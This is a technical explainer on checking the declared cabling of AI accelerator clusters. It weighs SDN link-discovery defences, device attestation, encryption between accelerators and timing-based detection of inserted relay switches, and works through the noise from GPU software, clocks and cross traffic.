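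The closest experimental evidence comes from software-defined networking, in which a central program, the controller, decides how all the switches forward traffic. The controller needs an accurate map of the network, and researchers have spent years studying how an attacker could add false links to that map.

The controller usually discovers links by sending an LLDP packet to switch A with an instruction to forward it through port 2. If the packet arrives at port 1 of switch B, which has no rule for forwarding it, B returns it to the controller, which records a cable between the two ports. This record is wrong if the packet crossed more than one link. Chen, Taylor and colleagues examined five open-source controllers and ten discovery protocols and found that every one was vulnerable to at least one kind of false link (*Rethinking Software-Defined Networking Link Discovery with Dynamic Randomization*,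 2026).

Chen and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attack. An attacker can invent a discovery packet, replay an old one, relay a genuine one to a different switch, or add forwarding rules that send a genuine one the wrong way. Cryptographic protection helps against invented packets and can help against replayed ones. It does not help against relaying or false forwarding rules, because the packet that arrives is genuine and unaltered. Other defences look for unusual delays, but Chen and colleagues expect these to fail against a switch that relays packets at full hardware speed.

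Their own system, ChameleonDisc, uses three kinds of probe:

- *Decoys* are ordinary LLDP packets, which an attacker can easily recognise.
- *Randomised probes* have different header values every time. They do not say where they came from, and only the controller has the table that links each probe to its origin.
- *Camouflaged probes* look like ARP requests, which computers send all the time to find each other's addresses. The controller sends one only when another probe indicates that a link has changed.

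If all three agree on a new link, the controller accepts it. If only the decoy disagrees, the controller treats this as interference with LLDP. If the randomised and camouflaged probes disagree, it uses the camouflaged probe's result and reports an advanced attack.

Chen and colleagues tested ChameleonDisc on emulated switches. They ran all four kinds of attack on a ring of five, and the system kept the false links off the map each time. They then emulated a data-centre network with 50 switches and 252 links, about half as many links as in Cisco's 256-accelerator cluster, and ran 100 relay attacks on it. The median time to detect and reject the false link was 4.06 seconds, and the longest was 7.21 seconds. The median time to confirm a genuine change was 4.53 seconds for a lost link and 1.37 seconds for a new one. The system used 46.6 per cent of one processor core on average, compared with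 33.6 per cent for the unmodified controller.

They also calculated how long an attacker would need to defeat the randomised probes by guessing. Suppose the attacker can add 100 forwarding rules to a switch, each of which catches one of the 65,260 packet types that the probes may use. The chance of catching a given probe is *P* = 100/65,260, or about 0.15 per cent. To create a false link, the attacker must succeed in three rounds in a row, and the expected number of rounds before this happens is

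1/*P* + 1/*P*² + 1/*P*³ ≈ 278 million

At one round every five seconds, that is about 44 years. The calculation does not cover an attacker who controls the switch and can relay every packet of an unfamiliar type. When Chen and colleagues tried this attack on the ring of five switches, it defeated both the decoys and the randomised probes. Only the camouflaged probe revealed the true link, because the switch did not relay ARP packets.

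If the switch had relayed those too, all three probes would have shown the false link. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker would avoid this, because redirecting ordinary traffic disrupts the network and exposes the attacker. They also assume that no single compromised switch or server sees the traffic of most of the machines. They trust only the lead controller.

These assumptions suit an operator defending a network against an intruder, but not a verifier. In an AI cluster, the prover normally runs the controller and could write any map it liked, so the verifier would have to run the controller instead. The prover would still control all the switches and see all the traffic, and there would be no honest operator to notice a disruption. The intruder also wants the map to show a link that does not exist, whereas a prover who inserts a device between node 7 and leaf 3 wants it to show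 the declared link. If the device forwards all traffic, every probe will arrive at the declared port and ChameleonDisc will detect nothing.

### Signed identities

Some false reports are possible only because a device can claim any name. Attestation addresses this by having the device sign a statement about its identity, firmware or configuration. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the device creates a pair of keys, preferably in a dedicated security module. The private key stays on the device, and the verifier receives the public key before any check takes place. A check might then go as follows:

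1. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number, called a challenge.
2. The device measures its own state, for example by computing a fingerprint of its firmware.
3. It signs the measurement and the challenge together with its private key.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares the measurement with the approved value.

The random number prevents the prover from reusing an old answer. If the key cannot leave the device, another switch can no longer impersonate leaf 3. Attested firmware would also make a switch's list of neighbours more credible, because the verifier would know which program produced it. The scheme fails if the prover can extract the key or tamper with the measurement, and O'Gara and colleagues consider both the security module and the measuring hardware likely targets.

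A valid signature proves that something with access to the key answered after the verifier sent the challenge, but it reveals little about the wiring. Its validity depends only on the key, the challenge and the signed statement, so a relay that passes on every bit unchanged does not affect it. Leaf 3's signature would be equally valid whether Leaf 3 was at the other end of the declared cable, behind an inserted switch or in another building.

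Signatures from both ends of a link are evidence that the two devices are connected, but they do not show that the connection is direct. If leaf 3 signs a statement that its port 7 received a signed message from node 7, the message could still have passed through a relay. To rule that out, the verifier needs to check something that a relay would change, such as the response time, which is the basis of distance bounding.

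Signatures also don't reveal equipment that never signs. In the example cluster, the verifier could collect valid signatures from all 44 declared devices and still not know whether there was a 45th.

### Encryption between endpoints

If node 7 and leaf 3 check each other's identity and encrypt their traffic with an agreed secret key, a device inserted between them can't read the data, and it can't alter the data without being detected. It can still delay, discard or copy the encrypted data, and see how much passes and when.

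If each cable has its own encryption, every switch decrypts the data before sending it on, so the prover could still access it there. O'Gara and colleagues propose encrypting data between accelerators instead, which avoids this. They note that this encryption would also protect a developer's model from theft, and that securing computation across several accelerators probably requires it anyway. This gives chip makers a commercial reason to build the hardware.

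O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if the hardware isn't available, the chips could challenge each other at random intervals to prove their identity. They expect this to be less secure. Traffic between challenges would be unprotected, and an inserted device could forward the challenges to the right chip while doing anything with the rest of the data.

Encryption protects the verifier only if the prover can't get the keys or the decrypted data at either end. It could also make network taps harder to use, because a tap would record encrypted data, which the prover would have to reproduce exactly to answer a later challenge. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to combine identity checks on many kinds of device into one system that controls how many chips are connected.

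### Topology certificates for cloud GPUs

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a way to identify accelerators without a key from the manufacturer. It is meant for a customer who rents a GPU and wants to know whether it is the model on the invoice and whether the provider has swapped it for another. The "topology" in the title is the internal layout of one chip, not the cabling between chips.

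A GPU contains many processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, and some are closer than others to a given part of the memory. A small program measures how long each unit takes to read from different memory regions. A certificate contains cryptographic hashes of the program, its settings and a summary of the timings. A verifier can check the summary against the certificate without a GPU.

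Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs. Over six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, the timings of a typical unit varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. The internal layouts of different models were also easy to tell apart. The B200 consists of two joined dies, and its 148 units fell into two groups of 74. Reads took 278 cycles within a die and 308 cycles between dies. The older V100 has a single memory domain and showed no division.

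The evidence that the timings can identify an individual chip is weaker. Alpay and Alpay's program matched the timings of all 358 units on two GPUs to the right GPU, but the two GPUs were different products. They rely on earlier research for telling apart two chips of the same model, which a verifier would need to do because a cluster typically contains hundreds of identical accelerators.

The certificate can also include a rough location estimated from network delays. For the B200, the estimate was within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a distant machine could relay the network test to a nearby one, and argue that the chip's fingerprint prevents this. However, the network test timed replies from an open port on the server, not from the GPU, so the certificate doesn't show that the fingerprint and the location came from the same machine. Alpay and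 Alpay describe the method as suitable for cooperative hosts and consider the manufacturer's own attestation stronger where it exists.

For a cluster, such certificates could at best help identify the accelerators in the declared graph. If a technician moved a B200's cable from leaf 3 to leaf 4, or the prover inserted a switch along it, the timings inside the chip would stay the same. Valid certificates for all 256 accelerators in the example would not confirm any of the 512 links.

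## Timing a link to detect an inserted device

A relay between node 7 and leaf 3 can pass on every signature unchanged, but doing so adds delay. If the verifier knows how long a signal should take on the declared link, an unexpectedly long round-trip time (from sending a probe to receiving its answer) is evidence of an inserted device. The added delay is probably a few hundred nanoseconds, which good clocks can easily measure. It is hard to detect with a GPU program that sends a message and waits for the reply, because the program's own work takes many times as long.

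### The parts of a round trip

The round-trip time on an idle network consists of five kinds of delay. The switch figures are typical values, and the endpoint figures come from measurements on GPU servers.

| Delay | Size in one direction at 400 gigabits per second | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | 4.9 nanoseconds per metre of fibre | Length of the cable |
| Serialisation | 1.3 nanoseconds for 64 bytes, 82 for 4,096 bytes | Size of the packet, speed of the link |
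| Error correction | At least 26 nanoseconds, plus decoding | Type of link |
| Switch forwarding | Roughly 100 nanoseconds to 1 microsecond per switch | Model of switch |
| Endpoint processing | Several microseconds if a GPU program sends the probe | Software, processors, clock speeds |

Propagation is the travel time of the light, and serialisation is the time between the first and the last bit of a packet leaving the port. Error correction takes time because the receiver has to collect a whole block before it can repair any of it. The standard for 400-gigabit Ethernet interleaves two blocks of 5,440 bits each. At the line's raw rate of 425 gigabits per second, these 10,880 bits take 25.6 nanoseconds to arrive, and decoding them adds further delay.

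A cut-through switch starts forwarding a packet as soon as it has read the address at the front. A store-and-forward switch waits until it has received the last bit, which adds another serialisation time.

Endpoint processing is by far the largest part of the round-trip time. In *GPU-Initiated Communication*, Baydamirli, Ismayilov and colleagues (2026) sent 8-byte messages between GPUs in different servers and timed the replies. On idle networks, the median round trip took between 5.9 and 25.3 microseconds, depending on the software and the servers. The cables and switches between the servers probably account for about a microsecond of this.

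The same components limit how fast an inserted device can be. A device that corrects errors before passing the data on needs at least 25.6 nanoseconds in each direction to collect the blocks, which adds at least 51 nanoseconds to a round trip, plus the decoding time. A verifier might therefore want a test that can detect an extra 100 nanoseconds as well as one that can detect several hundred. A passive splitter adds only the delay of its own short piece of fibre, so timing is practically useless for detecting it.

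### A 20-metre link with and without a device

Suppose the cable between node 7 and leaf 3 is 20 metres long. Light takes 98 nanoseconds to travel along it, or 196 nanoseconds there and back. Now suppose the prover inserts a small switch that adds 300 nanoseconds in each direction. This is an assumed figure, within the usual range for switches. The round trip then takes

196 + 2 × 300 = 796 nanoseconds

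or about four times as long as before. If the verifier could measure this part of the delay alone, a single probe would be enough to find the device.

However, a GPU program measures the whole round trip. A device that adds 600 nanoseconds would increase the fastest result of Baydamirli and colleagues by 10 per cent, from 5.9 to 6.5 microseconds, and their slowest by just over 2 per cent.

Timing the link between a node and a switch also requires the switch to answer the probe. A switch can forward a packet in well under a microsecond, but it usually leaves answering probes to a small general-purpose processor, which is much slower and less regular. If node 7 instead sends its probe through leaf 3 to another node, the round trip covers two cables and a switch, so an increase in the time does not show which cable has the device on it.

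Legitimate repairs also change the timing. Replacing the 20-metre cable with a 30-metre one adds 98 nanoseconds to the round trip, nearly the same delay as a fast inserted device might add.

### The threshold and the number of probes

Because individual round trips vary, the verifier averages many of them and compares the result with the timing baseline, the time expected if the declaration is true. If the average exceeds the baseline by more than a chosen threshold, the verifier treats the link as suspicious.

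The test raises a false alarm when the measured delay of a link with no inserted device exceeds the threshold, and it misses a device when the delay of the link containing it stays below the threshold. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and misses more common. Sending more probes reduces both errors, because the random variation in the average delay shrinks with the square root of the number of probes.

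Let *σ* be the noise, meaning the standard deviation of a single measurement, and *δ* the shift that the verifier wants to detect. For *n* independent probes, the standard deviation of the average is *σ*/√*n*. The threshold has to satisfy two conditions:

- It must be *z*₁ standard deviations above the baseline, where *z*₁ depends on the acceptable rate of false alarms. For 1 in 10,000, *z*₁ is 3.72.
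- It must be *z*₂ standard deviations below the average for a link with a device, where *z*₂ depends on the acceptable rate of misses. For 1 per cent, *z*₂ is 2.33.

Together, the two distances make up the whole shift, so *δ* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂) × *σ*/√*n*. Solving for the number of probes gives

*n* = ((*z*₁ + *z*₂) × *σ* / *δ*)²

With 1 microsecond of noise and a shift of 100 nanoseconds, *n* is about 3,650. The threshold is then about 62 nanoseconds above the baseline. The number of probes rises quickly as the shift gets smaller:

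| Shift in the round trip | Probes needed with 1 microsecond of noise |
|---|---|
| 600 nanoseconds | 102 |
| 300 nanoseconds | about 410 |
| 100 nanoseconds | about 3,650 |
| 10 nanoseconds | about 365,000 |

Even the largest number is affordable. At 5.9 microseconds per round trip, 365,000 probes take a little over two seconds.

One microsecond also seems a fair guess for the noise. In Baydamirli and colleagues' fastest program, when the server's processor had been idle beforehand, the median round trip took 5.9 microseconds and 99 per cent took less than 8.9. When the processor had been busy, the figures were 5.2 and 5.6. If the times followed a normal distribution, the noise would be about 1.3 microseconds on the idle processor and 0.15 on the busy one. These values are rough, because real delays have longer tails than a normal distribution. At the lower noise level, about 80 probes would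 be enough to detect a shift of 100 nanoseconds.

This calculation assumes that every error is random and independent, but many of the errors in these measurements are neither. Its result, that GPU software is adequate for finding inserted devices, may therefore be too optimistic.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Averaging more probes does not remove an error that affects every probe in a session. If a lower processor clock speed makes each probe 100 nanoseconds slower, for example, the average also rises by 100 nanoseconds. The test for a 100-nanosecond shift would then raise an alarm on an honest link 99 per cent of the time. If the same error instead occurred while the verifier was measuring the baseline, a device that added 100 nanoseconds would go undetected 9,999 times out of 10,000.

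Experiments by Baydamirli and colleagues indicate how large such systematic errors can be. On each of two kinds of hardware, they compared several programs on the same pair of servers. In some programs the GPU instructs the network card to send a message, while in others it passes the request to the server's main processor. NCCL and NVSHMEM are NVIDIA's communication libraries. The minimal programs do only what the hardware requires.

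| Program | Median round trip, H200 servers, 200-gigabit link | Median round trip, GB200 servers, 400-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, through the main processor | 5.9 microseconds | 7.5 microseconds |
| Minimal, from the GPU | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| NCCL, from the GPU | 10.5 | 14.4 |
| NVSHMEM, through the main processor | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| NCCL, through the main processor | 16.3 | 17.5 |
| NVSHMEM, from the GPU | 21.5 | 25.3 |

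Changing the program on the same servers altered the round-trip time by up to 18 microseconds, 30 times as much as the example device would. Every program was also slower on the faster link. Baydamirli and colleagues attribute at least part of this slowdown to the layout of the GB200 server, where the network card reaches the GPU's memory by a longer route. A verifier who applied one server type's baseline to another would be wrong by several times the delay they were trying to detect.

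Much smaller changes also affect the timing. Placing an 8-byte message directly in the instruction to the network card, so that the card doesn't have to fetch it from memory, saved 0.61 microseconds, almost exactly the delay of the example device. An automatic setting for the number of connections in NVSHMEM added 81 microseconds to the time to complete a write, although the path stayed the same.

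Clock speeds are harder to control than software because they change with load and temperature. When the main processor's clock rose from its base speed of 2.5 gigahertz to 4.0, the fastest program's round-trip time fell by 0.67 microseconds, and the times for the other programs that use the main processor fell by 0.4 to 1.8 microseconds. If the verifier measured the baseline on a busy processor and tested the link on an idle one, a link with no inserted device would appear to have one. If the order were reversed, the change in speed could hide a real device.

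For GPU clocks, Baydamirli and colleagues fitted a simple formula to measurements at six speeds between 502 and 1,845 megahertz:

*T* = *C*/*f* + *B*

Here *T* is the time to complete a write, including the acknowledgement from the far end, and *f* is the clock speed. *C* is the number of clock cycles that the GPU spends on the operation, and *B* is the time that does not depend on the clock. With NVSHMEM on B200 GPUs, *C* was 16,987 cycles and *B* was 12.39 microseconds. A 6 per cent fall in clock speed, from 1,845 to about 1,730 megahertz, would therefore add 0.6 microseconds and look the same as the delay from the example device.

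Measuring at several speeds and using only *B* would probably reduce the error from changes in the clock, but *B* depends on the software as well as the network. On the same hardware, *B* was 10.30 microseconds with NCCL and 8.91 with NVSHMEM's other method. The software still made a difference of 3.5 microseconds after the correction.

Baydamirli and colleagues also checked their timer by making the responding GPU wait an extra 50 microseconds. The measured round trips rose by 49.6 to 50.3 microseconds. The largest error, 0.4 microseconds, is less than 1 per cent of the added delay, which is excellent for their purpose, but it is two-thirds of what the example device would add. They added the delay at the responder, not on the link, so the check gives little evidence of whether a verifier could find a device whose existence and delay were unknown.

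The verifier can reduce systematic errors by comparing measurements that share them. One method is to measure the same link on two dates, using the same program and servers, with the processors warmed up for the same time. This detects only devices inserted after the first measurement, so someone has to inspect the link before that measurement can count as a clean baseline. The verifier can also compare several links of equal length and type, which should reveal a device on one of them but not identical devices on all of them. Both methods depend on clock settings that the prover controls.

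### Two switches more or less

If software probes could reliably distinguish a path through one switch from a path through three, they might also be able to detect an inserted switch. *Move the Query, Not the Cache* (Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) reports relevant measurements from a cluster of H100 servers with 200-gigabit InfiniBand. The researchers tested one pair of servers on the same leaf switch and one pair connected through the spine to see whether GPUs in different servers could process each other's data quickly enough.

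They describe the results for both pairs as identical, and later as nearly the same. The small probe took 14.6 microseconds on the same leaf and 15.9 across the spine, while a larger transfer took 114.6 and 119.9. These differences of 9 and 5 per cent hardly matter to someone deciding where to send a query, but the 1.3-microsecond difference matters to a verifier because it is more than twice the delay of the example device.

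The 1.3 microseconds could well come from the switches. A path across the spine has two more switches in each direction, so if the time covers the round trip, the probe passes through four more. That would be 325 nanoseconds per switch, including the extra cables, which is plausible. But the larger transfer took 5.3 microseconds longer across the spine. Extra switches should add a roughly fixed delay, so they do not easily explain a difference four times as large. Some of that difference probably comes from the servers, and whatever caused it could have affected the small probe too.

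Ma and colleagues measured only one pair of servers for each kind of path and gave no figures for the spread, so their measurements cannot settle whether software probes detect extra switches. They timed 200 repetitions after 50 warm-up runs. If each timing had 1 microsecond of noise, the average would be accurate to about 0.07 microseconds, so random noise is unlikely to be the main problem. Testing the same two servers over both kinds of path, or many pairs of each kind, would be much more informative.

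Ma and colleagues also found a systematic error that would have been hard to predict. Inside a server with older A40 GPUs, a transfer between two processor sockets sometimes took 0.7 to 1.1 milliseconds on an otherwise idle path, but about 0.13 milliseconds when the path carried other traffic. They could not reproduce the slow result consistently and suspect a warm-up effect. A verifier who tested only idle links to avoid queues might have similar problems.

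### Probes of different sizes

Comparing small and large packets removes any error that affects both equally. On a direct link, the receiver has to wait for the last bit of a packet before it can answer. A store-and-forward device on the link has to wait for the last bit too, and then sends the whole packet again. The round-trip time for packets of *L* bytes, with answers of the same size, is

*T*(*L*) = *a* + 2*kL*/*R*

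where *a* includes everything that does not depend on size, *R* is the speed of the link and *k* is the number of times the whole packet has to arrive somewhere in each direction. On a direct link *k* is 1, and with one store-and-forward device it is 2.

At 400 gigabits per second, increasing the packet size from 64 to 4,096 bytes adds 161 nanoseconds on the direct link and 323 with the device. The verifier only has to check the slope of time against packet size, because an error in the cable length or in the fixed part of the endpoint processing changes *a* but not the slope. With 1 microsecond of noise and the same error rates as before, the test needs about 2,800 probes of each size.

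A cut-through device does not change the slope, because it starts forwarding a packet before all of it has arrived. It delays large and small packets equally, so the whole delay becomes part of *a*. Switches for AI clusters commonly support cut-through forwarding, and a prover who expected the packet-size test would presumably use it. The test can therefore catch a cheap device or a careless prover, but a normal slope is not evidence that the link is direct.

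The probes also have to be single packets. A store-and-forward device can receive the second packet of a long transfer while it sends the first, so it delays the transfer by only about one packet's time, however long the transfer is.

Endpoint software can itself make transfer time rise with message size. When Baydamirli and colleagues placed the message directly in the instruction to the network card, the GPU took about 0.1 microseconds to write each extra 16 bytes, more than 150 times as long as their 200-gigabit link took to serialise them. Letting the card fetch the message from memory avoids this problem, though fetching also takes longer for larger messages. Ma and colleagues found that a single group of GPU threads sent data at only 18 to 25 gigabytes per second, even over connections inside a server that could carry several times as much. The rise in transfer time then reflected the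 speed of the sending program and revealed little about the connection.

### Distance bounding

An inserted device might also defeat a simple timing test by answering the probe itself. If the probe is a standard message with a predictable answer, a device in the middle of the cable can reply early, and the round trip will look slightly short. The verifier needs an answer that only the declared device can give, and only after the probe arrives.

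Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a solution in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993). They wanted to stop an attacker from relaying messages between a genuine device and someone who believes that the device is nearby. With leaf 3 as the responder, their protocol works as follows:

1. Leaf 3 chooses a list of random bits and sends a cryptographic commitment to it. This fixes the bits without revealing them.
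2. The verifier sends one random bit. Leaf 3 immediately combines it with the next bit on its own list, answering 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. The verifier records the time this takes.
3. They repeat the exchange many times.
4. Leaf 3 reveals its list and signs a record of all the bits that both sides sent. The verifier checks the commitment, the answers, the signature and the times.

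A relay without the key does not have leaf 3's bits. It can forward each challenge and wait for the answer, which takes extra time, or it can guess. Each guess has a one-half chance of being correct, so the chance of guessing correctly in all *k* rounds is 1 in 2^*k*. With fourteen rounds, that chance is below 1 in 10,000.

Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn adapted the idea for cheap radio tags in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol* (2005). The verifier and the tag share a secret key. Before the timed part, they exchange random numbers and use them with the key to calculate two lists of bits. In each timed round, the verifier sends a 0 or a 1 to select a list, and the tag answers with the next bit from that list. The tag only has to look up a bit during the timed step, and it doesn't have to sign anything afterward.

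The simpler protocol needs more rounds. An attacker can question the tag in advance with guessed challenges. Half the time the guess is right, and the attacker knows the answer. Otherwise the attacker has to guess the answer, and is right half the time. The attacker therefore has a three-quarters chance of answering correctly in each round, and it takes 33 rounds to bring the chance of passing them all below 1 in 10,000.

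The response time gives an upper limit on the distance:

*d* ≤ *v* × (*t* − *t*ₚ) / 2

Here *v* is the speed of the signal, *t* the measured round-trip time and *t*ₚ the shortest time in which the responder could produce its answer. If the verifier overestimates *t*ₚ, the calculated limit will be too low and a relay could go undetected. Each microsecond of uncertainty in *t*ₚ corresponds to about 100 metres of fibre. If the verifier knew nothing about the processing time and set *t*ₚ to zero, the fastest GPU round trip of 5.9 microseconds would show only that the responder was at most about 600 metres of fibre away. That might confirm that leaf 3 is on the site, but it would not show that the 20-metre cable is direct.

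Both protocols reduce the timed step to a minimum so that *t*ₚ is small and almost constant. A standard 400-gigabit Ethernet link cannot reduce it as far, because it sends whole packets and has to collect blocks for error correction. The verifier would probably need a special circuit near the port in both the network card and the switch to answer short challenges without involving any other processor. The circuit's key would also need protection from the prover, who might otherwise copy it into the inserted device.

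### TopoGuard+

Research on software-defined networks has produced a timing check that runs automatically. In *Effective Topology Tampering Attacks and Defenses in Software-Defined Networks*, Richard Skowyra and colleagues (2018) showed how an attacker could evade earlier protections and add a false link to the controller's map. In one attack, two compromised computers on different switches relay discovery packets to each other, so the switches appear to be directly connected. The researchers' defence, TopoGuard+, includes a component that estimates the delay of each new link.

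The controller puts an encrypted timestamp into the discovery packet. The packet travels from the controller to switch A, across the link to switch B and back to the controller, which calculates the total time. The controller also measures how long messages take between itself and each switch, and subtracts both times:

link delay = total time − time to switch A − time from switch B

The controller treats the new link as suspicious if the result is far above the normal range for links it has already accepted.

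This works when the relay is slow. Two ordinary computers that receive, process and resend packets can easily take much longer than a cable, but a switch that forwards packets in hardware is far faster. The discovery packet would cross the example device only once, which would add 300 nanoseconds. To detect that, the controller would have to know two much longer delays to within a fraction of a microsecond, even though those delays include time spent in software on the switches and the controller.

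TopoGuard+ also learns its normal range from the network it protects. This is reasonable for an operator whose network was uncompromised before the attack. A verifier who arrives after the prover has built the cluster can't assume that, because the delays from any devices already inserted would be included in the normal range.

### Timestamps taken in hardware

Most of the systematic errors in GPU measurements occur before a probe leaves the network card or after its answer has come back. Many network cards can record the time at which a packet passes the port. Operators use this to synchronise clocks with the Precision Time Protocol, and a verifier could use the same timestamps to measure a link:

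1. Node 7's card sends a probe and records the time *t*₁.
2. Leaf 3 records the arrival of the probe at *t*₂.
3. Leaf 3 sends its answer and records the time *t*₃.
4. Node 7's card records the arrival of the answer at *t*₄.

The time on the link in both directions is (*t*₄ − *t*₁) − (*t*₃ − *t*₂). Suppose leaf 3 takes 5,000 nanoseconds to prepare its answer. On the direct 20-metre link, node 7 measures 5,196 nanoseconds in total, and subtracting 5,000 leaves 196. With the example device on the link, the totals are 5,796 and 796. (The figures leave out serialisation and error correction, which the baseline would have to include.)

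The two clocks can show different times, because each subtraction uses only one of them, but they must run at nearly the same rate. If the rates differ by 200 parts per million, about the most that Ethernet equipment allows, the error over 5,000 nanoseconds is 1 nanosecond.

Timestamps from network cards typically have errors between a few nanoseconds and a few tens of nanoseconds. With 20 nanoseconds of random noise, the sample-size formula gives two probes to detect a shift of 100 nanoseconds and about 150 to detect a shift of 10. The remaining systematic errors are also smaller. Some come from the circuits that encode the data, align the lanes and correct errors. The delay through these circuits can change slightly each time the link restarts, so the verifier should measure the baseline over several restarts.

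Dedicated equipment can be more accurate still. White Rabbit, a timing system that CERN and its partners developed for particle accelerators, synchronises clocks over kilometres of fibre to within a nanosecond. A nanosecond in the round trip corresponds to about 10 centimetres of cable. At that accuracy, the cable's labelled length would be a larger source of error than the clock, since a "20-metre" cable that is actually 20.5 metres long adds 4.9 nanoseconds to the round trip.

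| Method | What the measured time includes | Size of the errors | Can it detect the example device (600 nanoseconds)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU program | Link, switches, network cards, memory, processors and software | Tenths of a microsecond to many microseconds | Only if the clocks, software and servers stay the same |
| Timestamps in the network card | Link and the circuits next to the port | Typically nanoseconds to tens of nanoseconds | Yes, if the timestamps are genuine |
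| Dedicated timing hardware | Link and a known, calibrated circuit | Around a nanosecond | Yes, if the hardware is at both ends |

These figures apply only when nobody interferes with the measurement. The calculation depends on leaf 3 reporting *t*₂ and *t*₃ correctly. If its software overstated the time between them by 600 nanoseconds, it would hide the example device. To prevent this, the verifier could place trusted hardware at both ends of the link, or use a responder whose processing time has a known lower limit, as in distance bounding.

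An inserted device could also use the Precision Time Protocol to hide its delay. Delays in switches would otherwise disturb clock synchronisation, so some switches measure how long they hold each timing packet and write this time into the packet for the receiver to subtract. The device could write its own delay into the packet in the same way, and standard software would remove it from the measurement. A verifier therefore has to use the uncorrected times.

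### No direct test so far

We know of no published experiment that inserted a device on a link between AI servers and tried to detect it by timing. Amodo's published prototypes are for recording traffic and limiting bandwidth. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes another Amodo technique, which re-runs parts of a workload and compares the outputs, but the article does not mention timing. In the December survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that the technical tools for verification are not ready to deploy.

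The 600-nanosecond shift in the example is therefore calculated from an assumed device. Baydamirli and colleagues and Ma and colleagues made real GPU measurements, but neither group was trying to detect hidden equipment. Skowyra and colleagues did test their system against relays, but in a different kind of network and against slower ones.

A first experiment would need little more than two GPU servers, a leaf switch and a second switch to insert. One team could connect or remove the second switch in random order while another team, without seeing the cables, tried to tell from the timing when it was connected. The teams could repeat the trial after restarts, with different clock speeds and with a longer replacement cable, to measure how often legitimate changes cause false alarms. They could also record GPU round trips and network-card timestamps at the same time to measure how much the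 hardware timestamps improve detection.

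## How cross traffic disturbs timing tests

The timing examples so far were for an idle network. In a working cluster, a probe may have to queue at a port behind other data, called cross traffic. At 400 gigabits per second, each 4,096-byte packet ahead of the probe adds 82 nanoseconds. Four packets add 328 nanoseconds, slightly more than the 300 nanoseconds that the small inserted switch in the earlier example adds in each direction.

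*Cisco Data Center Networking Solutions* (Cisco, 2025) explains that queueing is the only part of network delay that varies once a network is running. Cable lengths, port speeds and switch forwarding times stay the same. When a probe takes longer than expected, the verifier has to work out whether a queue or an undeclared device delayed it.

### False alarms and hidden devices

On the 20-metre cable between node 7 and leaf 3, a signal takes 196 nanoseconds there and back, or 796 with the example device in the path. If the probe and its answer each wait behind four packets, the round trip takes 852 nanoseconds without the device, and the link appears to contain one. Cross traffic can also hide a device. If the verifier measured the baseline during heavy traffic and got 852 nanoseconds, a later test in light traffic would give 796 with the device in place, and the link would pass.

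Variation in the measurements can also hide a device. If queueing makes round-trip times vary with a standard deviation of 5 microseconds, the sample-size formula for the detection test gives about 2,500 probes to find a 600-nanosecond shift, compared with 102 when the standard deviation is 1 microsecond. That is still a small number of probes, but the formula holds only if the average load is the same during the baseline and the test. If probes wait behind an average of about seven more packets per round trip during the test, the extra delay is as large as the device's, and sending more probes doesn't help distinguish the two.

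Hardware timestamps at both ends of a link exclude queueing delay, because a packet has already left the queue when it passes the port. But a verifier who can't trust leaf 3's timestamps has to time a longer path between equipment they do trust, and that measurement includes the delay from the queues in between.

### Bursts and pauses

Training traffic disturbs timing tests especially badly because the accelerators finish a calculation at nearly the same moment and then all send their results, so traffic arrives everywhere at once. Khashab and colleagues observed that when one slow participant delays such an exchange, the other participants' ports are almost always either idle or sending at full speed.

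A port's queue grows when data arrives faster than it can leave, so a port can send at full speed without having a long queue. If two 400-gigabit streams meet at one 400-gigabit port for 10 microseconds, they leave a queue of 500 kilobytes, or about 122 packets, and the next probe waits 10 microseconds. If traffic then continues at 75 per cent of the port's capacity, the queue takes another 40 microseconds to empty. *Characterizing the Impact of Congestion in Modern HPC Interconnects* (2026) describes the same after-effect, in which a burst can end before the senders have reacted to it and the remaining queue then delays other traffic.

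Queue size also depends on how well the network spreads its load. Khashab and colleagues compared ordinary Ethernet with NVIDIA's Spectrum-X on 64 servers at 75 per cent load. For a typical pair of accelerators, the slowest 1 per cent of messages took at least 13 microseconds on ordinary Ethernet and 8 to 9 on Spectrum-X. For some pairs on ordinary Ethernet, the figure reached 22 microseconds. The operator could therefore change the delays by several microseconds just by changing how the switches balance traffic.

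Flow control causes another kind of delay. In many AI networks, a port with nearly full buffers avoids losing packets by sending a pause frame to the device at the other end of the cable, which then stops sending one class of traffic. A single frame can pause traffic for up to 65,535 units, each the time it takes to send 512 bits. At 400 gigabits per second, the maximum pause is 84 microseconds, which is 140 times the delay the example device adds to a round trip.

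Pauses can also spread, because a paused switch's buffers fill up and it then pauses its neighbours. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part III* (2026) points out that a pause stops all traffic in the class, including traffic unrelated to the congestion. A probe can therefore wait at a port that is sending nothing because a network card two switches away is stuck. Cisco says its switches isolate a stuck card only after a longer period, such as 100 milliseconds. Khashab and colleagues report no runaway pauses in more than two years of operating Spectrum-X, so the worst cases may be rare in well-run clusters.

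Some slowdowns last much longer than a test. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano et al., 2026) cites research in which performance problems caused by congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. A verifier who averaged an hour of probes during such a slowdown might get a stable but wrong result, which would make the link look as though someone had changed it.

### Which path did the probe take?

Large networks have many equally short paths between two nodes. In the 256-accelerator example, a leaf has 32 cables to the spines, and each spine has eight cables to the destination leaf. Traffic between rails therefore has 256 possible paths in each direction, and a round trip has 65,536.

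Ethernet switches usually choose a path by hashing five values in the packet header: the two addresses, the two port numbers and the protocol. Packets with the same five values therefore take the same path. AI traffic consists of a few very large streams with similar headers, so several streams can end up on one cable while other cables stay nearly empty. To avoid this, Spectrum-X switches choose among the least busy ports for each packet, so two consecutive probes can take different paths.

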